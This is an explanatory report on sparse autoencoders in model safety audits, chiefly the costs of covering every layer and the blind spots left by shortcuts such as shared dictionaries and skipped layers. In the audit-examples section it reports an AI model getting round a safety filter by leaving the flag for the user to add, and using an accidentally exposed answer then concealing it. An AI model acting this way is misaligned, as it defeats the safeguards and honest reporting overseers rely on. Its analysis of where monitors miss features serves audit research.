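# Blind spots from cost-saving shortcuts in sparse autoencoders used for safety audits

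## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why do auditors cut its cost?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes in the internal activity of a larger one and rebuilds it from a short list of learned parts. Researchers train SAEs on large language models because the raw activity is a long list of numbers, while the learned parts often match things a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. Safety auditors use SAEs to look for signs that a model is doing something its visible output does not reveal. An SAE normally covers one layer of one model, and a large model has dozens. Training, storing and labeling an SAE for every layer is expensive enough that people look for shortcuts, any of which might remove something an auditor needed to see.

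### Layers, activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, that vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector, so it accumulates the output of every layer so far. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each activation is 4,096 numbers long.

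Reading those numbers one at a time does not get far, because a single neuron tends to respond in several unrelated contexts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, attributed this to superposition, a hypothesis from earlier work on toy models. The idea is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is something the model itself represents, usually thought of as a direction in activation space. An activation $\mathbf{x}$ is then a weighted sum of feature directions $\mathbf{g}_j$:

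$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j a_j \mathbf{g}_j$$

with most of the strengths $a_j$ equal to zero on any given token.

Some arithmetic makes it clearer why this can work at all. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but vastly more can be nearly so. Two random unit directions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$. To read off feature $i$, project $\mathbf{x}$ onto its direction:

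$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i \approx a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(\mathbf{g}_j\cdot\mathbf{g}_i)$$

The second term is interference from the other active features. With 30 of them active at strength 1, it is roughly $\sqrt{30}/64 \approx 0.09$, which is small next to a signal of 1. With 4,096 active, it would be about as large as the signal. So superposition works well only if few features are active at once, which is also why an outside observer might be able to separate the features.

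*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, lists the assumptions behind SAEs: activations decompose into independent features, each feature is linear (a direction, with length representing strength), few features are active at a time, and there are more features than dimensions. These are working assumptions, and He and colleagues cite published counterexamples. If a model represents something in a way that is not a direction, an SAE cannot capture it in a single feature, however much it is trained.

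### The autoencoder, step by step

Papers often use "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the autoencoder learned. The distinction matters when asking what the autoencoder missed. This report therefore uses "latent" for an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary, following *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google's largest release of SAEs. A latent may or may not match a feature of the model.

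The encoder comes first. For an activation of length $n$ and a dictionary of $M$ latents, it multiplies the activation by a matrix with $M$ rows and adds a bias:

$$\mathbf{z} = W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$$

Each row is a detector for one latent, and $z_i$ measures how well the activation matches detector $i$. At this stage nearly all $M$ scores are nonzero.

A sparsity rule then silences most of them, leaving the latent activations $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$. Three rules are common.

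The L1 rule, which Cunningham and colleagues used, sets negative scores to zero (the ReLU function) and adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the latent activations. Because the penalty grows with both the number of activations and their size, the rule doesn't separate deciding which latents are on from estimating how strongly they are on.

TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. It is simple and gives exact control over sparsity. But He and colleagues point out that a latent can be set to zero merely because others scored higher on that token, which should concern an auditor. They trained with TopK and then converted their SAEs to fixed thresholds, partly to avoid this.

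JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, so that $f_i = z_i$ if $z_i > \theta_i$ and $f_i = 0$ otherwise. Whether a latent is active therefore doesn't depend on the other latents. McDougall and colleagues used JumpReLU for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs.

Next, the decoder rebuilds the activation from whatever survived:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

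Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction when it fires. These columns are the dictionary.

Training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss, which in the JumpReLU version is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the number of active latents multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The L1 version replaces that number with the sum of the activations, and TopK needs no penalty because its rule fixes the number of active latents. Training favors a latent if it reduces the squared error, averaged over the training text, by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. The loss does not measure meaning, danger or even the model's eventual output.

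### The standard measures

Papers on SAEs describe them with a handful of numbers, and the claims that a shortcut is harmless mostly rest on these.

The width of a dictionary, $M$, is its number of latents. The expansion factor, $M/n$, is the width divided by the length of the activation. He et al. trained dictionaries with expansion factors of 8 and 32, which for Llama-3.1-8B means 32,768 and 131,072 latents.

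L0 is the average number of latents active on one token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\,\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}$$

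A score of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means one no better than the average. Definitions vary slightly between papers. For their "explained variance", He et al. divide by $\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_2^2$ without subtracting the average, which makes the SAE look more accurate wherever the average activation is large.

The cross-entropy increase measures the effect on the model itself. Researchers run the model, swap in $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer, let the remaining layers carry on, and see how much worse the next-token predictions become:

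$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}(\text{model with } \mathbf{x} \leftarrow \hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \text{CE}(\text{model})$$

Some papers report this increase as a percentage of the original cross-entropy. If the swap raises a model's loss from 2.0 to 2.1, the increase is 0.1, or 5%.

For a sense of typical values, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contains measurements of several public SAEs. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the Llama Scope dictionary with 32,768 latents has an L0 of 32.0 and an FVU of 0.371. The one with 131,072 latents has an L0 of 35.1 and an FVU of 0.318. So about 35 latents, out of 131,072, account for a bit over two thirds of the variance on an average token. That is impressive compression. It also leaves nearly a third of the variance outside anything the latents describe, and making the dictionary four times wider recovered only about five percentage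 points. (What such figures hide is a later subject.)

### How an audit uses latents

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Circuits Updates*, a June 2026 collection of informal research notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. The team finds transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, then picks out important latents that are active in them. Der and colleagues' examples are latents for emotions like distress and for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents its situation as a test. The team can then use such a latent as a probe to monitor other transcripts, or as a node in an attribution graph, a map of which latents drive other latents and the final output.

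Picking out the latents is the laborious part. An SAE works on one token at a time, so a 2,000-token transcript at an L0 of 50 yields 100,000 latent activations from a single layer. Der and colleagues say a transcript usually yields thousands to millions, many of them about syntax or particular words. They trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole conversational turn, which gives one short list of latents per turn. A judge model preferred these latents 77% of the time for describing a turn completely, but they did worse than ordinary latents at identifying the turn (74% against 95%).

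Auditors more commonly narrow the list by ranking it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the report on a suite of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a Qwen3 model that began answering an English prompt in English and drifted into Chinese midway. The Qwen team ranked latents by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer and found a Chinese-language latent near the top. Suppressing it during generation removed the Chinese. Auditors can also run matched prompts with and without the suspected property and keep the latents whose activations differ.

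A latent is at first identified only by a number, so somebody has to label it. The standard method is to collect text on which it fires, show the text to a language model and ask what the examples share. To test the label, a model is then given only the label and has to predict which new passages activate the latent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used 40 passages of 32 tokens each to write a label. The passages came from a 10-million-token sample in which 15% of the latents in one 131,000-latent dictionary never fired, so those latents had no examples and got no label.

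Labels from a single pass are often too broad. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had AI agents propose labels, test them on purpose-built prompts and revise them. With the stronger models they tried, the revised label was better than the original for roughly 80% of latents. One latent was originally labelled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting" but responded mostly to informal French, so an auditor searching the labels for French would have missed it.

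Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model) gives examples from real audits. In one, a safety filter stopped Claude from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. Claude agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave an opening in the script and a comment telling the user to add the flag at launch. While it wrote this plan, latents related to evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, giving the auditors information that the transcript alone did not, since the text mentioned none of these things. However, a separate tool that turns activations into sentences suggested that Claude regarded the workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the circumvention without showing that Claude thought it was wrong.

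A second case from the same card matters more for blind spots. Claude ran a database search that was too broad, and the results exposed an answer it was not supposed to look up. It then used the answer and concealed that it had. No concerning latents were active while it wrote the search, and Anthropic took that as a sign that the exposure was an accident. Latents for cheating and for privileged information fired only after the answer appeared. Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, and the contrast within the transcript supports it. But the lack of active latents during the search is only informative if the dictionary has a latent that would have fired if Claude had meant to find the answer.

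Auditors also test what a latent does by steering, which means adding or subtracting its direction while the model runs. In one case, amplifying a latent for "unsafe and risky code" unexpectedly made Claude search for credentials less often, because it began to refuse the task.

Auditors also use latents to monitor models at scale. *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an automated pipeline that used latents for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress to check samples of transcripts during training. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic estimated that a latent for panic and anxiety was active on about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. In the same audit, Anthropic compared checkpoints from different stages of training and inspected the latents whose activity had changed most. All of these methods can find only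 what the latents in the dictionary represent.

### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is something the model computes that affects its behavior but that no latent shows to the auditor. If the reconstruction drops noise that no later layer uses, the auditor loses nothing. If a latent captures something perfectly but nobody inspects that latent, the miss is a fault of the audit rather than the dictionary.

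Suppose a model has a feature for "this conversation is a test" and behaves better whenever that feature is active. An SAE can obscure this feature in several ways.

The dictionary may have **no latent** for the feature. McDougall and colleagues treat it as known that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, but they list how much this matters in practice as an open problem.

A single latent may fire both on tests and on something unrelated, such as school homework, and be labeled "exams and quizzes". An auditor who sees it fire may then ignore it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando examined a latent for which "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" were still competing descriptions after several rounds of testing. Their system flags such latents, whereas a one-shot label would have included only one of the two meanings.

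A latent may fire on only some of the cases it seems to cover. For example, the dictionary may have a "test" latent that looks good but doesn't fire on coding tests, perhaps because a narrower latent for coding exercises fires instead. Cunningham and colleagues found a harmless version in a small model, where one latent fired only on apostrophes but missed those in "they'll" and "don't", which other latents handled. Anyone using the first latent as an apostrophe detector would see that every hit was correct and never learn about the misses. For a monitor, this is probably the worst kind of failure, because every check on the cases where the latent does fire comes back fine.

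The feature may sit partly or wholly in the **reconstruction error**, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The model still uses all of $\mathbf{x}$, but the auditor has only the latents. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, this error accounts for a third of the variance.

The forms overlap because a feature with no latent of its own usually ends up in the error, in other latents, or in both. An SAE trained without shortcuts can have all of these problems too, so finding one in an SAE trained with shortcuts does not by itself show that the shortcuts caused it.

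An auditor who wants to detect a known concept, such as evaluation awareness, can do so without the dictionary. Given labeled examples of tests and non-tests, the auditor can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, directly on $\mathbf{x}$. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review large evaluations in which simple baselines like this were better than SAEs at detecting a concept the researcher had named in advance. They explain this partly by the fact that a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the activation it came from. They argue that SAEs are for cases where nobody knows yet what to look for and the dictionary supplies the candidates. If they are right, the case for using SAEs in audits rests on unknown concepts. This is a problem because auditors have no labeled examples of an unknown concept that would help them notice that the dictionary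 lacks it.

### What full coverage costs

The encoder and decoder are each a matrix of $n \times M$ numbers. With $n = 4096$ and an expansion factor of 32, and ignoring the small bias terms, one SAE has

$$2 \times 4096 \times (32 \times 4096) = 4096^2 \times 32 \times 2 \approx 1.07 \text{ billion parameters}$$

*Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti et al., 2024) uses this example to argue that training one SAE per layer is becoming impractical. The SAEs for all 32 layers would total about 34 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the model under inspection, and would cover only the residual stream. He et al. trained SAEs at four sites in every layer (including the attention output and the MLP output) and at two widths, which makes 256 SAEs. By the same arithmetic, these total roughly 170 billion parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model.

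For training, Ghilardi and colleagues split the compute into two parts. Let $A$ be the cost of running the model over the training text and caching the activations, and $T$ the cost of training one SAE on them. One run of the model yields activations for every layer, so $A$ appears once however many SAEs follow:

$$\text{total cost} = A + LT$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. From the totals they give for Pythia-1B, a small research model with 16 layers, $A$ works out at about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ floating-point operations and $T$ at about $0.67 \times 10^{18}$. Training the SAEs is then some 86% of the bill, which explains why most of the economies aim at the $LT$ term.

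*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s for training one SAE, with an expansion factor of 64, on one layer of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At that rate, covering all 28 layers would take about 3,250 GPU-hours. Such estimates are rough, since training a similar SAE on the same text for another model of nearly the same size took 352 GPU-hours. This much compute is within reach of a large lab but is a lot for an academic group, and the training must be repeated for every new model and every width or sparsity setting that someone wants to compare.

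Storage adds to the cost. An activation of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes 8 kilobytes. Saving the activations from 32 layers for a billion tokens of training text takes about 262 terabytes of disk.

Labeling the latents adds to the cost. Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that writing labels with an open 70-billion-parameter model costs about $200 per million latents. Testing whether each label predicts which passages activate its latent costs far more, at $588 per 100,000 latents, or about $5,500 if Claude 3.5 Sonnet does the testing. Their figures and the arithmetic above give the following for Llama-3.1-8B at an expansion factor of 32.

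| | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| SAE parameters | 1.07 billion | 34 billion |
| Latents | 131,072 | 4.2 million |
| Cached activations, 1 billion tokens | 8.2 terabytes | 262 terabytes |
| Writing labels (70B open model) | $26 | $840 |
| Checking labels (70B open model) | $770 | $24,700 |
| Checking labels (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | $7,200 | $231,000 |

The cost of writing descriptions also depends on the labeling model. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) puts the cost of describing every latent in a 25,000-latent dictionary for GPT-2 at $65 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. People save money by sampling. To compare the interpretability of their SAEs, Ghilardi and colleagues scored 64 randomly chosen latents from each, out of 32,768 in the case of Pythia-1B, citing annotation cost as the main reason for not scoring more.

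The largest public effort so far is Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for reading Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025), producing the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. The five models have about 44 billion parameters combined, so the tools are more than twenty times as large.

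### The shortcuts

Teams cut this bill in three main ways, apart from leaving layers out.

The first is to share one dictionary among several neighboring layers. Training one dictionary for each of $G$ groups, instead of one for each of $L$ layers, reduces the training compute to $A + GT$. This saved roughly half the compute in Ghilardi and colleagues' tests. It also leaves fewer latents to label. A crosscoder also shares latents across layers, by reading several layers into one set of latents and rebuilding each layer with a separate decoder, but it takes a lot of compute to train.

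Transferred initialization trains a separate SAE for each layer or model, but starts from the weights of an SAE already trained on another layer or model. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started the SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 from those for the corresponding base models, then finetuned them on chat data. This initialization made training converge faster.

Auditors can also use a narrower dictionary. Halving the width halves the number of parameters and labels, and leaves only $A$ unchanged. Fewer latents are then available to represent each of the model's features.

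Leaving layers out is so common that people rarely think of it as a shortcut. A comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the main open suites (Llama Scope, both generations of Gemma Scope, Qwen-Scope) cover every layer. But *DLM-Scope* (2026), which compares diffusion language models with ordinary ones, typically trains on six layers per model. Frontier labs have tended to train wider dictionaries rather than cover more layers. In He and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the widest dictionary had 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4, and each project covered a single layer.

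Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for every layer of every model, with widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents and target L0 values of 10 and 100. Four selected layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model, have a fuller range, with widths of 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and, for the residual stream, 1 million, and L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. In the largest model, which has roughly sixty layers, the selected layers are 16, 31, 40 and 53. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one set of these SAEs, recommends the four-layer subset for anyone who is not tracing full circuits, with a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and a medium L0 of 30 to 60. The other layers have no medium-L0 SAEs. An auditor who follows this advice on the largest model has no SAE between layers 16 and 31, and so relies on whatever the model computes there still being visible at layer 31.

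## How much do features change from layer to layer?

Sharing a dictionary, transferring weights and leaving layers out all assume that neighboring layers hold nearly the same information. The residual stream makes this likely. Write $\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $F^{(\ell)}$ for everything that the layer's attention block and MLP add to it. Then

$$\mathbf{x}^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{x}^{(\ell)} + F^{(\ell)}(\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)})$$

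A feature that layer 5 writes into the stream therefore stays there, pointing the same way, until some later layer writes over it.

How similar the stream looks before and after a layer depends on how much the layer adds to it. Suppose a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream and perpendicular to it. The stream turns by 5.7 degrees, and the cosine similarity between before and after is 0.995. The added vector accounts for about 1% of the new stream's squared length, which is the measure an SAE's reconstruction loss uses. Fifteen such additions, one for each layer from 16 to 31 in the Gemma Scope 2 example, would account for about 13% if they were all perpendicular to one another. Two adjacent layers can therefore look almost identical even though the 1% difference contains everything the later layer computed.

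### Angular distance

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measured how alike layers are in order to find ones they could delete. Their measure is the angle between the activations at two layers, divided by $\pi$:

$$d(\ell, \ell+n) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

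A distance of 0 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0.5 means that they are perpendicular. The 5.7-degree turn above is a distance of 0.03. The researchers measured the distance at the last token of each text, because only that token's activation depends on the whole text, and averaged the results over 10,000 texts.

In seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, the deeper layers were generally the most alike, but blocks of layers that included the last one were among the least alike. The published maps rescale the distances separately for each block size, so they show where a model changes least but not the size of that change.

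Gromov and colleagues then deleted the block of layers with the smallest distance between its input and output, and repaired the model with a little finetuning. Llama-2 models kept their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, until 45–55% of their layers were deleted, compared with only about 20% for the Qwen models of the time. These models date from 2023, and Gromov and colleagues suggested that heavily trained models may have less redundancy, so the percentages may not carry over to newer ones.

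Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning) fell as soon as any layers were removed. Those layers barely changed the direction of the residual stream, but the model needed them for some tasks.

Angular distance also ignores length, so two vectors with the same direction but different lengths have a distance of zero, as *FinerCut* (2024), another paper on deleting layers, points out. Activations tend to grow longer with depth, so a threshold that suits one layer can be wrong for another. Even so, Ghilardi and colleagues use angular distance to choose which layers should share an SAE.

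### Matching latents between layers

Angular distance compares whole activations, but an auditor wants to follow individual features. Researchers follow features by training an SAE on each layer and matching latents between layers. The latents' numbering is arbitrary, so latent 500 at layer 7 has no special connection to latent 500 at layer 8.

The cheapest way to pair them is **decoder cosine similarity**, $\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_k$, where $\mathbf{d}_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_k$ are the two latents' decoder directions, scaled to length 1. This needs no text at all, only the weights. **Co-activation** instead compares when the latents fire. With $f_j$ and $f_k$ for their activations on the same token, one version is

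$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

which is 1 if the two always fire in proportion and 0 if they never fire together. Researchers can also remove the earlier latent's contribution while the model runs and check whether the later latent changes. That is slow, but it is the only one of these methods that tests for cause.

Cosine similarity and co-activation can disagree completely. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for pairs of SAEs trained at the same place in a model, even when both reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents can write the same direction but never fire on the same token (cosine 1, co-activation 0), or always fire together but write perpendicular directions (cosine 0, co-activation 1). Between layers, the model may also rotate a feature, so a low cosine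 can mean either that the feature has disappeared or that its direction has changed.

Some of the apparent change between layers is also training noise, because two training runs can divide up the same space differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two SAEs with different random starting weights do not learn the same latents, even at a single layer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) adds that the spaces spanned by groups of latents are more reproducible than the latents themselves.

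### What persists, appears and vanishes

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) compared the firing of every pair of latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, over 10 million tokens. Some latents barely changed from layer to layer. For example, a latent for the word "panic" had a counterpart in each of the first six layers, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between each layer and the next. But more than half of the latents at each layer had no counterpart in the next, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

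Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined the same GPT-2 dictionaries and got much lower figures. Only 16% of latents had no match from layer 1 to layer 2, rising to 30–40% in later layers. The difference comes mostly from what counts as a match. Balcells and colleagues required a correlation of 0.95, which they chose by reading pairs of labels until the two meanings seemed equivalent. Cho and colleagues required a decoder cosine of 0.3, three times the average for random pairs. A percentage of "features that persist" therefore means little without its threshold. Neither set of figures comes with the obvious baseline, the mismatch between two SAEs trained on the same layer.

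The first step is an exception in Cho and colleagues' figures. They found no match at layer 1 for 86.8% of GPT-2's layer-0 latents. The layer-0 SAE reads the residual stream before any attention block has run, so it can only represent which token is present and its position. In Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, 82.8% of latents had no match at the first step and 51.9% had none at the next, but the share later fell below 5%.

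Gemma-2-2B's later layers look more stable than GPT-2's when latents are compared one by one, but less stable when whole subspaces are compared, so either model could seem the better candidate for a shared dictionary. Cho and colleagues took the 50 main directions of each decoder and measured their alignment on a scale from 0 (perpendicular subspaces) to 1 (identical ones). After the first step, GPT-2's alignment stays above 0.9, while Gemma's averages about 0.5. At GPT-2's first step, alignment is 0.26, and by a rough calculation two random subspaces of that size would score about 0.22.

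In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) tested how many layers a feature persists for in Gemma-2-2B. They first multiplied each SAE decoder direction by its latent's threshold, which grows with depth, as does the length of the activations. They then paired every latent in one layer with exactly one in another, minimizing the squared difference between the SAEs' weights. A language model judged whether the labels of paired latents meant the same thing. For starting layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually and remained significant for about five layers.

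Balagansky and colleagues also tried skipping a layer by encoding the activation at one layer, replacing each latent with its partner in the next, and decoding the result as though the skipped layer had run. From layer 10 onward, this made next-token prediction only slightly worse, which is probably the best direct evidence for the premise behind sharing. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. That failure may be due more to the SAEs than to the model, since the L0 of the early SAEs varied between 59 and 141 from layer to layer, and skipping layers worked better when they used SAEs with similar L0s.

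A feature that has no match in the next layer's dictionary might still be in the residual stream, which would make it a blind spot. Balcells and colleagues tested this by projecting the next SAE's reconstruction error onto the old latent's direction. If the SAE had missed a feature that was still there, the projection should grow with the old latent's activation. They saw no sign of this and concluded that such features probably no longer exist downstream, perhaps because they split or merge. However, the test looks only along the old direction, so it would not reveal a feature that the model had rotated and the SAE had left in the error.

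New features often come from combinations of old ones. In GPT-2, a latent for Estonia at layer 2 fires almost only when two layer-1 latents both fire, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, including Estonian ones. Other latents become narrower. One at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in courtrooms, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 responds only to the courtroom sense. An auditor who reads layer 2 would see that the text concerns evidence but not which kind.

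*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) examines where new features enter Gemma-2-2B. It compares each latent with the latents of three other SAEs, which cover the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP output and the current layer's attention output. A latent that resembles one in the previous stream and nothing else was probably carried forward. If it resembles an MLP or attention latent but nothing in the previous stream, it is probably new. After layer 18, the share of new latents fell and the share carried forward rose. This is roughly the reverse of what Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2's later layers, though the model and measure differ.

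Laptev and colleagues also removed the supposed predecessor and checked whether the later latent switched off. The closest match by cosine worked clearly better than a random pick from the five closest, so cosine does carry causal information. But it is much better at finding latents copied from an earlier layer than latents formed by combining earlier ones. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for triples in which a latent already in the stream and a latent in the MLP's output together predict a latent in the next layer. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the target moved by at least two of its own standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, they found 38,125 strong triples. In 88.0% of these, neither source latent had a cosine of 0.7 or more with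 the target, so matching by cosine at that threshold would have missed the connection. A threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%.

The result was weaker for the larger Gemma-3-4B. The figures were 53.6% and 18.9%, and Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked triples for that model. These are percentages of triples, not latents, so a target with many partners is counted many times. Still, a feature that a layer builds from several others is likely to look new to anyone comparing directions. Auditors may want exactly this kind of feature, such as "this request is a test" built from several weaker cues.

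*ScopeSAE* (2026) offers some evidence from a different method, which chooses one layer's activation for each token. Of 100 features checked on their top tokens, 87 drew all of their selected activations from a single layer. This suggests that one latent rarely serves several layers equally well when training allows a choice of layer. It doesn't prove that the concepts exist at only one layer, because a selector can keep choosing the same layer even when several would work.

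### Training only on what is new

The studies that match latents across layers start from ordinary SAEs, each trained on its own layer, and compare them afterwards. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, built the distinction between old and new information into the training. They select a few layers of a model and fit an affine map, meaning a matrix $A$ and a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$, that predicts each selected layer's activation from that of the selected layer before it. They then train the later SAE only on the remainder:

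$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x}^{\text{later}} - (A\,\mathbf{x}^{\text{earlier}} + \mathbf{c})$$

They call the result a residualized SAE, or ReSAE. A matrix can rotate as well as copy, so a feature that merely turns between the two layers counts as old here, whereas matching by cosine would list it as one feature lost and another gained. What remains in $\mathbf{r}$ is whatever the intervening layers computed that is not an affine function of the earlier activation. To get back a full activation, Poduval and colleagues run the chain in the other direction:

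$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{later}} = A\,\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{earlier}} + \mathbf{c} + \hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

The Pythia-1.4B experiments used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, with 65,536 latents per SAE and L0 values of 40, 80, 160 and 320. Ordinary SAEs trained with the same settings served as a comparison. The maps predicted a large fraction of the variance in the later activations, which is consistent with the premise behind sharing.

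The ordinary SAEs explained more variance at every L0, between 0.823 and 0.902 against 0.780 to 0.864 for the ReSAEs. Some of this gap follows from the design. Subtracting the two equations shows that the error at the later layer is

$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{later}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{later}} = A\,(\mathbf{x}^{\text{earlier}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{earlier}}) + (\mathbf{r} - \hat{\mathbf{r}})$$

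so the earlier layer's mistakes travel along the chain and the later SAE's own mistakes come on top.

The order was reversed on cross-entropy. Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions, each computed from the activations of an unmodified run. The ReSAEs gave better next-token predictions at every L0. At an L0 of 320, their reconstructions raised the model's cross-entropy by about 6%, from 2.260 to 2.398.

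In **sequential replacement**, which is harder, each SAE reads a stream that earlier replacements have already altered, as happens when someone intervenes at several layers in one run. The ordinary SAEs did better at low L0, and the ReSAEs overtook them only at 160 and 320. Poduval and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that with too few latents the SAE cannot encode enough of the remainder, and the affine chain cannot restore what is lost. This limits ReSAEs in practice, since many public SAEs have an L0 well below 160.

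The experiments on Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model, kept L0 at 160 and used every fourth, sixth or eighth layer from layer 2 to layer 26. As expected, the affine maps predicted less as the layers got farther apart. But the ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs at all three spacings, in both kinds of replacement. With clean inputs, they raised the cross-entropy by only 0.026 to 0.058. In sequential replacement, they raised it by 0.743 to 1.093, compared with 1.591 to 2.371 for ordinary SAEs. Even the smallest sequential increase, 0.743, is a poor result, because it roughly halves the probability that the model typically gives the correct token.

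Poduval and colleagues conclude that training on the remainder makes the SAE favor directions that take part in later computation over those that merely pass information along. But their comparison is confounded by the number of active latents. A ReSAE reconstruction of layer 18 in Pythia uses the latents of all four SAEs, because the chain carries the earlier reconstructions forward. At an L0 of 80, that is up to 320 active latents, against 80 for the ordinary SAE. With clean inputs, only the last replacement affects the output, because it overwrites the effects of the earlier ones. The ReSAEs may therefore have done better partly because they had more latents. A fairer test would give the ordinary SAE at layer 18 four times the L0.

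The extra latents might explain the better predictions, but the result still shows that explained variance and cross-entropy can rank two kinds of SAE in opposite orders, so higher explained variance doesn't guarantee better predictions.

Tests of individual latents gave mixed results. **Sparse probing** checks whether a handful of latents is enough to classify text. **Targeted perturbation** removes the latents for one concept and checks that only the matching classifier changes. **Spurious correlation removal** deletes the latents for a misleading cue and checks that the useful signal remains. The last two tests can pick latents from all layers together or from each layer separately. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

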